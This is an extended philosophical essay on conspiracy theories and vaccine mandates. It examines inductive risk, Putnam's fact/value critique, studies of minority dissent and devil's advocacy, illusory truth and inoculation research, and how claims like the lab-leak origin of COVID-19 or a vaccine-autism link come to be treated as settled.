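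To assess the claim about safety, we have to know which vaccine and which harm he means. In Denmark, Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 children and found that those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were slightly less likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who had not. But some COVID-19 vaccines do cause heart inflammation in a small number of people, mostly young men, so he could be wrong about autism and right about heart inflammation. He might also ask how well a vaccine stops people from infecting others, since that is a common justification for a mandate. Measles vaccines do this much better than COVID-19 vaccines, whose protection against infection fades.

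The claim about intention is a factual claim about what officials wanted, though it may sound like a value judgement because he makes it angrily. It is also ambiguous. Officials who impose a mandate are openly trying to control what people do, so in one sense he is obviously right, but a conspiracy theory needs a hidden purpose. The US government dropped its COVID-19 vaccination requirement for federal employees in May 2023, which is hard to explain if the purpose was permanent control, although he might reply that the plotters had already got what they wanted.

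Trust depends partly on what institutions have done, and some have carried out real plots. Before American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, the CIA used a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover while it tried to obtain DNA from his family. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) found that after the story came out, vaccination rates fell more in the Pakistani districts where Islamist parties had more support. A mother who suspected the next vaccination team of spying was probably wrong about that team, but her suspicion wasn't unreasonable. People who agree about everything the health service has done can still disagree about how reliable it must be before she should trust it with her child.

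Even the claim about liberty has a factual part. Britain recommends childhood vaccines without requiring them, while Italy has required ten since 2017. Ministers in both countries can read the same safety studies. They may disagree about how far the state should go to protect one child from another family's choice, or they may expect different numbers of parents to vaccinate voluntarily. The proposal would protect only the first disagreement, which is about values.

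After this sorting, the man could give up his beliefs about autism and the secret plan and still oppose mandates as firmly as before. On this view, that would be a good outcome, and a survey that recorded only whether he agreed with the slogan could miss it. It would be worse if somebody used the Danish study to argue that he should also drop his objection to compulsion, because the study doesn't address whether compulsion is justified.

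### How sure is sure enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner would have objected that values enter even the first row of the table. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he argued that no amount of evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He thought it obvious that we should want more certainty about a possibly lethal ingredient in a drug than about a possibly faulty batch of belt buckles.

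A little algebra makes this precise. Let p be the probability that a vaccine is safe. Let a be the cost of calling it safe when it isn't, and r the cost of calling it unsafe when it is safe. Calling it safe has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × a < p × r

which rearranges to

p > a / (a + r)

Someone who thinks it is nine times as bad to call an unsafe vaccine safe as to fail to call a safe one safe should call the vaccine safe once the probability that it is safe exceeds 90%. Someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad should wait for 99%. If the evidence puts the probability at 95%, they will disagree about whether the question is settled, although neither has misread the evidence.

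The obvious reply is to separate the factual part of the claim from the value judgment. Scientists can report the probability, or the number of serious reactions per million doses, and let parents and legislators decide whether that is safe enough. Richard Jeffrey defended a similar division of labour in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% must accept the hypothesis that it is 95%, so she still has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis.

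In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed that this is a practical difficulty. Different pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats given dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and disagreed about how many showed cancer. A pathologist has to classify each borderline slide before anyone can calculate a probability. If she counts doubtful cases as cancer, she risks needless regulation, and if she doesn't, she risks letting people come to harm. She could report both counts, but a large study involves many such choices, and nobody can report every combination.

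So the reply fails when the result depends on how researchers handled borderline cases, as it may with a rare side effect of a new vaccine, but works well when no plausible choice would change the answer. If p is 99.99%, someone should refuse to accept that the vaccine is safe only if they think a wrong verdict of "safe" is more than 9,999 times as bad as the opposite mistake. The Danish study's margin of error ran from a 15% lower risk of autism among vaccinated children to a 2% higher one. A very cautious parent might worry about the 2%, but however cautious they are, those figures are not evidence that the vaccine is a major cause of autism.

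This suggests that the proposal should also require whoever declares a question settled to say how much certainty they required and what mistakes they wanted to avoid. That would not ensure that they can judge reliably whether the evidence meets their standard.

### Words that describe and judge at once

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked the idea that we can divide what we say into descriptions and evaluations. His standard example is the word "cruel". Calling a teacher cruel both criticises him and describes how he treats children, and a historian can call a ruler cruel to explain why his subjects rebelled. Putnam accepted that we can distinguish facts from values for a particular purpose, but he rejected the assumption that every claim must be one or the other, and that we can't reason about values. He added that scientists rely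 on values such as coherence and simplicity when they choose between theories.

Many words in the argument about mandates, such as "coercion", "plot" and "safe", both describe something and judge it. Someone defending the proposal can try to separate the description from the judgment. "The mandate is coercive" might become "unvaccinated children can't attend school" and "it is wrong to pressure parents in this way". Everyone can accept the first statement as fact and still argue about the second.

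This often works, and in the hiring example it separates a measurable gap from the dispute over what to call it. But we can't always find a neutral description that conveys everything the original word did. Suppose one country fines parents who refuse, another keeps their children out of school, and a third pays a bonus to parents who agree. Which of these is coercion? Many people would say that a threat is coercive because it leaves someone worse off than she is entitled to be. On that account, we can't tell whether excluding a child is coercive until we know whether the child had a right to the place, which is a moral question. If we avoid the word and only list the penalties, we may leave out what the parents were complaining about.

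Putnam's argument counts more against a rule that sorts sentences by type than against Dearden's rule. Dearden asks only whether contrary views are contrary to reason, and that question makes sense for a claim that mixes description with judgement. "The Tuskegee study was cruel" is a mixed claim, since it describes and condemns an American government study in which doctors left hundreds of Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. It is hard to see how a reasonable person who knew the facts could deny it. But mixed claims have no obvious expert to settle them, so two people who reason carefully may sort some of them differently.

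Anthropic wants Claude to approach moral questions with the same rigour and humility as empirical ones, and it compares ethics to open questions in physics. Putnam might have liked this position. On this view, calling a question one of values doesn't end the discussion, though moral disagreements are no easier to resolve.

### When a theory expresses distrust

Some people who repeat a conspiracy theory may not fully believe it. When a man says that mandates are a plot, he may mainly mean that he doesn't trust the government and resents being told what to do. If so, arguing with him about secret plans doesn't address his main concern.

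People sometimes give survey answers that they can hardly have believed. For *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018), Schaffner and Luks showed Americans two unlabelled photographs, one of the crowd at Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration and one of the visibly larger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which had more people. Shortly after Trump's inauguration, 15% of his voters picked the emptier picture, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Most of that 15% could presumably see the difference and were showing support for their side. But the other 85% didn't do this, so the experiment doesn't suggest that insincere answers are the norm. It also asked only about crowd size, so the result may not apply to conspiracy beliefs.

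The case that conspiracy talk mainly expresses distrust is weaker than it once looked, because another finding that seemed to support it has a simpler explanation. In *Dead and Alive* (2012), Wood, Douglas and Sutton found that people who gave more credence to the theory that Princess Diana faked her death also gave more credence to the theory that someone murdered her. They suggested that a general belief in official cover-ups linked the two contradictory theories. In *Just Dead, Not Alive* (2023), van Prooijen and colleagues pointed out that most people reject both theories, and that their low scores on both questions produce the correlation even if hardly anybody believes both. Distrust may still explain why people are drawn to a theory that they sincerely believe.

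The table's row for trust can account for some of this. A doctor could tell the man that the evidence rules out a link with autism and also take seriously his complaint that officials have misled people before. OpenAI has adopted a similar approach for more troubled users. In October 2025, it added guidance that when people express distress or ungrounded beliefs, the assistant should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas.

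But someone has to decide which claims the slogan contains, and the speaker may not accept the list. He might say that he is talking only about the plot, and that liberty is a polite substitute for what he believes. Or he might not have separate views about safety, intention and compulsion until an interviewer asks for them, so that the sorting partly creates the opinions it was supposed to reveal. And if he distrusts the health authorities, he has little reason to trust a table they have filled in. If they rule that one of his claims is settled and another is merely a value, he may see this as one more attempt to manage him. Dividing his sentence into claims can't fix that distrust, and the authorities may have to earn his trust first, for instance by publishing their data and admitting past abuses.

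## Does meeting false beliefs improve the thinking of others?

Mill defended hearing false opinions partly because he thought people understand a true belief better, and hold it more securely, if they have met someone who denies it. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim since the 1960s. Their results suggest that a mistaken person can improve other people's thinking, but the effect depends a lot on how the others encounter the mistake.

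### A minority that sees things differently

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and his colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six people. Two people in each group were secretly working for the experimenters and called every slide green. This made the other four slightly less accurate. They called the slides green in 8.42% of their answers, whereas people in a control condition correctly saw them as blue. Most of those who had heard the wrong answers also became more likely to say "green" when they later sorted colours between blue and green.

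Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, thought a dissenting minority could help people even if it didn't convert them. She argued that people who disagree with most of their group look at the question from the majority's point of view, because they assume the majority is probably right. They don't assume this about a minority, so a persistent minority makes them look at the question again from several points of view.

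Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues (1990), in *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information*, describe a test from 1987. People saw strings of letters such as "tNOWap" and named the first three-letter word they noticed, which was always the capitals read forwards. Some then learned that a minority of their group had read the capitals backwards ("WON"), and others learned that a majority had. Everyone then searched more strings for words. Those who had heard about a minority read forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words. Those who had heard about a majority favoured reading backwards and did no better than a control group.

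The 1990 experiment tested memory in 66 female students, who heard three lists of 14 words and wrote down the first category they noticed in each, which was fruit. Some then learned that one person in their group of four had noticed birds first on all three lists, while others learned that three people had. All the students later heard the 42 words again and tried to recall them. Those who had learned of a consistent minority recalled 60% of the words, compared with 48% for those who had no feedback and 39% for those who had learned of a consistent majority. Hearing about the disagreement on only one list made little difference. In a second experiment, a minority that kept changing its answer didn't improve recall either.

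The differences are large, but each condition had only about 13 students. More seriously for Mill's claim, nobody in these two experiments was wrong, since "WON" really is in the string and a person can notice birds before fruit. The experiments show that people benefit from learning that someone else sees a task differently, which isn't quite the same as benefiting from a false belief. An earlier study comes closer. People looked for shapes hidden in drawings, and those who heard a minority's answers went on to find correct answers that the minority had not suggested.

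Later results are mixed. Peterson and Nemeth (1996), in *Focus versus flexibility*, found that minorities encouraged flexible thinking, but majorities could help with tasks that required concentrating on one thing. Martin and Hewstone, in *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving*, gave people a problem and one of three solutions to it, then asked them to solve a similar one. They reported a result that contradicted Nemeth's theory.

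### Does the dissenter have to be sincere?

Veber suggested that a good actor could replace a committed opponent in the classroom. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth describes two of her studies that bear on this. In the first, groups of four decided how much compensation to award for an injury. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the experimenters could write everything a participant read from the others. Every participant favoured a low award. In some groups, another member argued for a high one, using the same arguments whether she presented them as her own opinion or the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

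Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the apparently sincere dissenter considered both sides, but those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view, the opposite of the intended effect.

The second study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. One was known to disagree with the position she argued, one was known to agree with it, and the third's views were unknown. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each participant proposed as many solutions as possible. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. The devil's advocate who was known to believe what she was arguing did no better than the other two. Nemeth suspects that people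 respond to the courage of someone who volunteers an unpopular view, and that they see no point in trying to persuade someone who is playing a part. Her account doesn't give the size of the differences between groups.

This is less damaging to Veber than it first looks, because the "sincere" dissenter in the second study was the experimenters' accomplice, typing from a script. She helped the others because they thought she was giving her own opinion, while a devil's advocate who really held the view she argued for didn't help them. The benefit depended on what the audience believed about the dissenter. So an actor could provide it if the audience didn't know she was acting, though a teacher may not want to deceive students in that way.

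Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) also found that groups that sincerely disagreed were less inclined than groups with a devil's advocate to look only for information that supported their preferred choice. Nemeth does accept one substitute for sincere disagreement, which she calls "a clone of authentic dissent". In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she recommends spending several days writing pages about why your own decision is wrong and then answering questions about them. This is much closer to Lycan's semester as a dualist than to ten minutes of playing devil's advocate in a meeting.

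### Groups in which everyone starts out wrong

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) provides the best evidence that mistaken people can help one another. In the study, groups of three students chose one of four pilots for an airline. Each pilot had ten attributes, such as the ability to concentrate for long periods or a reputation as a know-it-all. The best pilot had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six attributes per pilot, selected so that the three weaker pilots looked better. A group could identify the best pilot only if its members pooled what they knew.

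The experimenters asked the students for their preferences and then put them into groups whose members agreed or disagreed. Some groups received all the information as a check on the task.

| Before the discussion | Number of groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same weaker pilot | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
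| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |

When every member of a group choosing a pilot had preferred a wrong candidate, disagreement among them raised the group's chance of choosing the best one by 19 percentage points. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%, including more about the best pilot. Members of one unanimous group didn't mention any of the pilots' attributes. They just compared preferences and picked the pilot they all liked.

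The effect of purely mistaken disagreement is statistically fragile, because only two of the 28 unanimous groups chose correctly, and if one more had, the difference would not have been significant by the usual test. The evidence that having one correct member helps is much stronger. Greater variety of opinion did not improve decisions further. Groups with two opinions chose the best pilot 44% of the time and groups with three 43%, although their Hill–Shannon diversity would be 1.89 and 3 respectively.

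Other studies have mixed results. When Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of task in 1985, 12% of the groups meant to disagree found the best answer, compared with 24% of those meant to agree, but their method produced the intended mix of opinions in at most 15 of 57 groups. *Group-level integrative complexity*, by Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, found that disagreement helped groups distinguish more points of view, but that groups combined those views better if they stopped to recap the discussion step by step. Outside the laboratory, four decades of research on disagreement among managers had not produced consistent findings, according to *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 78 articles.

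It also matters that the students in the 2006 study were wrong because their information, though true, was incomplete. They had reasoned sensibly from it, and each knew something the others didn't. A person who believes the missile theory because he saw a maintenance record that the inquiry missed would be in a similar position, and the investigators should want to talk to him. Someone who repeats a video that everybody has already seen gives them no new information.

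### When people hear a false claim again and again

In these experiments, people had a problem to solve and time to think about it. But many people meet false beliefs as claims they scroll past or overhear. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. This is called the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign that it is true.

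In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. After they corrected for this, repeating a statement raised its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Earlier studies had found the effect even when people knew the relevant facts or were paid for accuracy.

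Contact with a false claim can make people more likely to believe it, which we would not expect from Mill's argument. The danger depends on the claim, because repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. "The Earth is flat" may be too absurd for repetition to help much, but repetition is more likely to increase belief in "Vaccines cause autism", since parents can't tell from everyday experience that it's false.

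The results also varied a great deal between studies and depended heavily on how people first encountered a claim. Ye and colleagues conclude that asking people to judge whether a claim is true when they first see it, or clearly marking its accuracy, may reduce the later influence of repetition. Mill's calm bystander at a debate is already judging what he hears, so he is probably less affected by repetition than someone who half-reads the same claim on a phone. If 400 people in a population of 1,000 repeat theories about a plane crash, most of their neighbours will come across those theories without stopping to judge them.

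### Inoculation as a substitute for opponents

In 1961, the American psychologist William McGuire began testing something close to Mill's idea of dead dogma. He chose beliefs that his students had probably never heard anyone dispute, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. In an experiment he ran with Demetrios Papageorgis, students' agreement with such beliefs fell from about 12.6 to 6.6 on a 15-point scale after they read a strong attack on them. Agreement after the attack was only 7.4 among students who had first read arguments for the beliefs, but 10.3 among those who had first read some objections along with replies to them.

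This is good evidence for Mill's view that people are easily argued out of beliefs they have never had to defend. It also shows that a page of text can provide much of the protection. McGuire compared the method to a vaccine, which uses a weakened germ to prepare the body for a stronger one. Psychologists now use the method against misinformation. According to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, an inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them and then refutes the claim in advance. It can address a particular falsehood or a general technique, such as emotional manipulation. People either read the refutation, in passive versions, or have to think of their own, in active ones.

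Does it work? A treatment could make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, or it could just make them suspicious of everything. Suppose a woman calls 70% of false headlines false, but also 30% of true ones. If these figures change to 80% and 20%, she has become more discerning. If they change to 80% and 42%, she is no better at telling the two apart and has only become readier to say "false". Signal detection theory, a method of separating these changes, measures discernment as

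d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of false headlines she calls false, F is the share of true headlines she calls false, and z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. In this example d′ is 1.05 at the start, 1.68 after the first change and still about 1.05 after the second.

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025) applied signal detection theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that this result directly contradicts an earlier reanalysis of eight studies. Sander van der Linden, who co-authored the meta-analysis, helped create *Bad News*, a well-known inoculation game.

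The dispute continues. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a preregistered study in India, found no significant improvement in players' ability to tell true headlines from false ones. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) accept that inoculated people recognise manipulative techniques when a researcher asks them to, but doubt that people do so unprompted among ordinary posts.

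Researchers have also questioned some of the most cited evidence. *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticised a 2023 meta-analysis by Lu, Hu and colleagues that the American Psychological Association had relied on. In *Correction*, published the same month, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) acknowledged including a study without full random assignment but said that removing it gave comparable results.

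Even if inoculation works as well as its supporters think, it isn't quite what Mill wanted. Passive inoculation presents an objection with its refutation, as the teachers he complained about did, and it deliberately uses a weak version of the objection. Active inoculation is closer to Mill's "contrivance" because people have to do some of the work themselves.

Researchers also tend not to measure understanding, which is what he cared about. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies, measures how credible people find misleading content and how likely they say they are to share it. A student could do well on both measures and still be unable to explain the lighthouse at Dunkirk. Inoculation may therefore replace living opponents in keeping true beliefs stable, but there is much less reason to think that it replaces them in bringing about understanding.

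### Are conspiracy believers the dissenters in these experiments?

People who believe conspiracy theories have some of the qualities that made Nemeth's dissenters useful. Many are sincere, they are usually in a minority, and they stick to their position. But unlike the students choosing a pilot, they may not have worked out their views separately or from their own information.

Surveys have long found that people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others. In *Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (1994), the sociologist Ted Goertzel reported this pattern among 348 New Jersey residents and suggested that some people treat each theory as evidence for the rest. For *Conspiracist Ideation in Britain and Austria* (2011), Swami and colleagues made up a theory about the energy drink Red Bull. Austrians who believed existing conspiracy theories were more likely to accept it, though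 they can't have investigated it, because it was invented for the study. Some of the pattern could come from people who tend to agree with any survey statement, and some from a general distrust of the powerful, which may be reasonable in someone officials have deceived before.

Ratings of two contradictory theories can be positively correlated even when nobody believes both, as van Prooijen and colleagues argued. Wood, Douglas and Sutton found such a correlation for the Princess Diana theories, which seemed to show that believers accept theories that contradict each other. Suppose 100 people rate the missile theory and the insurance theory of the crash from 1 to 7. Ninety accept the inquiry's report and give both theories a 1. Five give the missile theory a 6 and the insurance theory a 3, and five do the reverse. The correlation across all 100 people is +0.66, even though no one believes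 both theories and, among the ten doubters, a higher rating for one always goes with a lower rating for the other.

Van Prooijen and colleagues found something similar in real data from more than 7,000 adults. Ratings of contradictory theories were positively correlated overall, but among people who rejected the official account the correlations were inconsistent and, on average, slightly negative. So believers are probably less incoherent than the earlier research suggested. This makes them somewhat better opponents of the kind Mill had in mind, since it is hard to learn much from someone who holds two theories that can't both be true.

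*Overconfidently Conspiratorial* (Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand, 2025) reports eight studies of 4,181 American adults. People who believed conspiracy theories tended to overestimate how well they had done on tests of numeracy and perception, even after the researchers allowed for their actual scores. They also greatly overestimated how many people agreed with them. Only 12% of the 150 theories had majority support among participants, but believers thought they were in the majority 93% of the time. For example, the 8% who thought the Sandy Hook shooting was staged guessed, on average, that 61% of people agreed with them.

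Other people can still learn from them, since Nemeth's results depend on what the audience thinks of the dissenter and not on how well he judges himself. Confidence may even make him more effective. In an experiment that Nemeth and colleagues describe, a lone dissenter had more influence if he chose the seat at the head of the table, because the others thought him more confident. But a confident dissenter could also win more converts to a false view. And a man who thinks most people already agree with him has little reason to gather the evidence that would persuade them. Stubborn minorities were valuable in Kitcher's and Zollman's models because they gathered such evidence.

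Beliefs add less variety when they are correlated. Suppose 20% of a population doubts the official account of each of ten unrelated events. If people judged each event independently, the Hill–Shannon diversity of their combinations of opinion would be 149. If the same 20% doubted all ten accounts, there would be only two combinations, with a diversity of 1.65. Real populations lie between these extremes. The more people's doubts come from one general suspicion, the more a researcher who scores each event separately and adds up the results will overstate the number of independent views.

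### An experiment on Mill's claim

None of these studies tests whether people who face living opponents understand a truth better years later. Nemeth measured thoughts and solutions on the same day, and inoculation researchers mostly measure how people judge headlines. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* describes mixed evidence about how long kinds of protection related to inoculation last.

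A direct test could randomly assign students to learn how we know the Earth is round in one of four ways. The first group would study only the evidence. The second would also read flat-earthers' objections with replies, the third would argue with an actor or a chatbot that they knew was playing a part, and the fourth would argue with a real flat-earther. A year later, researchers would ask the students to explain the evidence and to find the mistake in an argument they had not seen before. Comparing the last two groups would show whether anyone needs to hold the false belief for students to benefit from arguing against it.

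That difference might be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 400 students in each group, and more if the students learned together in classes. They would also have to count how many students the opponents converted, since some of Moscovici's participants started calling blue slides green. Flat-Earth theory would be a better subject than the vaccine theory, because a student who came to believe it would be unlikely to hurt anyone.

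## Can settled falsehoods be identified reliably?

Nobody running that experiment would doubt that the Earth is round, but most disputed beliefs are harder to judge. Anyone who wants false beliefs to die out, wants to filter them out of a diversity score, or uses a rule that relies on the word "settled" has to identify which beliefs are false first.

### Should we distrust conspiracy theories as a type?

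One shortcut would be to distrust every conspiracy theory. Generalists think conspiracy theories deserve distrust as a class, whereas particularists think each should be judged on its own evidence. *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism* (Boudry and Napolitano, 2023) traces the two names to a 2010 paper by Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor.

Most philosophers who write about conspiracy theories are particularists. One of them, Charles Pigden, points out that history is full of plots, so anyone who refused on principle to believe in them would have to reject the standard accounts of Julius Caesar's assassination and the Gunpowder Plot, along with much of the daily news. He is clearly right under the neutral definition of a conspiracy theory, but many generalists use the term more narrowly. *Genuine Generalism* argues that the usual dispute is merely verbal, because each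 side is correct given what it means by "conspiracy theory".

The two sides can also share much of their reasoning. Suppose that 5% of theories accusing an air force of secretly shooting down an airliner are true (an invented figure). A theory that a missile hit the plane then starts at odds of 19 to 1 against. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false raises its probability to 34%, and evidence that is 1,000 times as likely raises it to 98%. Generalists are therefore right that the theory starts out unlikely, though strong enough evidence can overcome this, as particularists argue. Dentith (2023), in *Some Conspiracy Theories*, reaches a similar compromise from the particularist side, treating generalists' criticisms as useful guidelines for judging particular theories.

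A single starting probability for all conspiracy theories, such as 5%, would be too low for some and too high for others. In January 2020, for example, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, and officials blamed a technical fault for three days before they admitted it. Theories that officials are hiding their role in a disaster have a better record than theories about faked moon landings. Noordhof (2025), in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, proposes sorting them more finely, by four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them.

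### When a theory needs more and more conspirators

In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), Brian Keeley finds one warning sign in what believers have to assume as time passes and nobody uncovers the plot. He does not object that conspiracy theories are impossible to refute, because real conspirators hide evidence, so we should expect some of it to be missing.

At first, the missile theory requires only a missile crew and a few officers to be lying. When the radar records show no missile, the believer has to add the radar operators, then the people who examined the wreckage, the foreign laboratory that checked their work, and finally the journalists who looked for a cover-up and didn't find one. By then he distrusts nearly everyone who could have told him anything about the crash. Keeley argues that such wide distrust undermines our grounds for believing almost anything, including the reports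 that first made the believer suspicious.

A large plot is also hard to keep secret. Suppose each conspirator has a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the plot in any year, independently of the others. Ten people have a 90% chance of keeping the secret for ten years, but 1,000 people have a chance of about one in 22,000.

The believer could answer that most of these people needn't be lying, since one forged laboratory report might deceive 1,000 honest officials. He could also object that Keeley assumes our institutions are mostly trustworthy, which is the point in dispute. Keeley doesn't claim to have a rule that separates good conspiracy theories from bad ones in advance. His argument is strongest against a theory that has grown in this way after several independent investigations, and it gives us little reason to dismiss a theory when it first appears.

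### How people exposed Watergate and the Tuskegee study

In June 1972 police arrested five men who had broken into the Democratic Party's headquarters in Washington. President Nixon's press secretary called it a "third-rate burglary", and anyone who accused the White House of a cover-up that week would have had little evidence. Reporters and the FBI then traced money from the burglars to Nixon's re-election campaign. In March 1973 one of the burglars told the judge that witnesses had lied under oath. A Senate committee learned that summer that Nixon had recorded his conversations, and a year later the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over the tapes. On a tape made six days after the break-in, he agreed to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation.

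The Tuskegee study lasted from 1932 to 1972. The US Public Health Service told about 400 Black men with syphilis that it was treating them for "bad blood", and it withheld penicillin even after the drug became the standard treatment. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, began objecting in 1966. After his superiors chose to continue the study, he gave documents to the Associated Press, which published the story in July 1972.

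In both cases the evidence improved as people investigated further, so nobody had to keep adding conspirators to explain why it was missing. Most of it came from insiders and documents, and it reached the public through judges, senators and reporters whom the conspirators did not control. A country without independent courts or newspapers would expose fewer of its real plots, so the absence of an exposed plot there is weaker evidence that none exists.

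Tuskegee also complicates the calculations of how likely a secret is to be exposed. The researchers deceived the men in the study but published results in medical journals from 1936 onwards. Many doctors could therefore have exposed the study, but those who saw nothing wrong with it had no reason to.

### Where did COVID-19 come from?

Authorities can also call an open question settled. The laboratory-origin hypothesis of COVID-19 includes the claim that researchers engineered the virus and the claim that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory studying it. The main rival hypothesis is that the virus passed to people from animals, probably at a market in Wuhan.

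| Date | Who | Position | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Facebook | Starts removing claims that the virus is man-made or manufactured | Calls the claims "debunked" |
| March 2021 | Joint WHO–China team | Spread through an intermediate animal is the leading explanation | Laboratory incident "extremely unlikely" |
| May 2021 | Facebook | Stops removing the claims | None; cites continuing investigations |
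| August 2021 | US intelligence agencies | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favour animals, one favours a laboratory, three are undecided | Low for animals, moderate for a laboratory |
| February 2023 | US Energy Department, according to press reports | Favours a laboratory | Low |
| January 2025 | CIA | Favours a research-related origin | Low |
| June 2025 | Advisory group to the World Health Organization (WHO) | Available evidence points towards animals, but no hypothesis is excluded | None; China had not shared important data |

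In intelligence reports, "low confidence" means that the information is scant, fragmentary or doubtful. The CIA added in 2025 that a natural origin and a laboratory origin both remained plausible, so its announcement did not show that the people whose posts Facebook had removed were right. The White House did not prove them right either when it replaced the government's COVID-19 information site in April 2025 with a page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin. As of late 2026, the origin of the virus is still unresolved.

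Facebook wrongly treated the question as settled, and its wording conflated two claims. Most US agencies thought in 2021, with low confidence, that nobody had engineered the virus, but a natural virus could still have escaped from a lab. A user who read "man-made" on a list of debunked claims could easily have concluded that experts had ruled out both engineering and a lab escape.

The rule lasted 107 days. Platforms later ended broader measures against misinformation. Twitter stopped enforcing its policy on COVID-19 misinformation in November 2022, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025. These decisions changed what people could post but added no evidence about Wuhan.

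### The CDC changes its page on autism

Facebook's list of false claims in February 2021 also included the claim that vaccines cause autism. The evidence against that claim was, and still is, much stronger, but the main US public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has changed its position. The CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) told parents that researchers had found no links between vaccine ingredients and autism. On 19 November 2025, the agency rewrote the page at the direction of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whom Koda, reporting for CNN, describes as a longtime anti-vaccine activist.

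In its new text for *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC called the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", saying that researchers had not yet ruled out a link with the vaccines given to babies. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed above the text that disputed it, with an asterisk added. The agency explained in a footnote to the April 2026 version that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee.

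The CDC was right that researchers have studied the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine much more than some of the others that babies receive. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine found the evidence on diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccines inadequate to accept or reject a link to autism. But no study can rule out every possible effect, however small, so no claim held to that standard could count as evidence-based. The agency also acknowledged that official reviews had found, with a high strength of evidence, no association between the MMR vaccine and autism, but it discounted the studies because they were observational.

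Some of the CDC's other evidence was weaker. A large Danish study found no increase in risk from aluminium in vaccines, but the CDC picked out its finding of a higher rate of Asperger's syndrome among children born between 2007 and 2018. Checking 40 subgroups at the usual 5% threshold should produce about two "significant" results by chance, even if aluminium has no effect.

Scientific bodies responded quickly. In *Statement on CDC’s Changes to Guidance on Vaccines and Autism* (2025), McNutt and Dzau, the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Medicine, objected that the CDC had cited the National Academies' work without its wider context. They also supported the statement that vaccines do not cause autism. A WHO committee that met on 27 November examined 31 studies published since 2010 and found no causal link, according to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms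 no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). It had reached the same conclusion several times between 2002 and 2012. The psychiatrist Eric Fombonne told The Transmitter that for years no scientist had thought the question needed more research, which was probably a slight exaggeration.

One of the studies that the CDC described reported a threefold risk of autism in boys who received the hepatitis B vaccine in their first month, but it included only 31 children with autism. A toxicology journal retracted it in May 2026 over the objections of both researchers, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts study linking hepatitis vaccine to autism*. By then officials had shown the study twice to the CDC's vaccine advisers, the second time just before the advisers stopped recommending the vaccine at birth for babies whose mothers test negative. NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted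 Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reported that the site still referred to the study after another edit in July.

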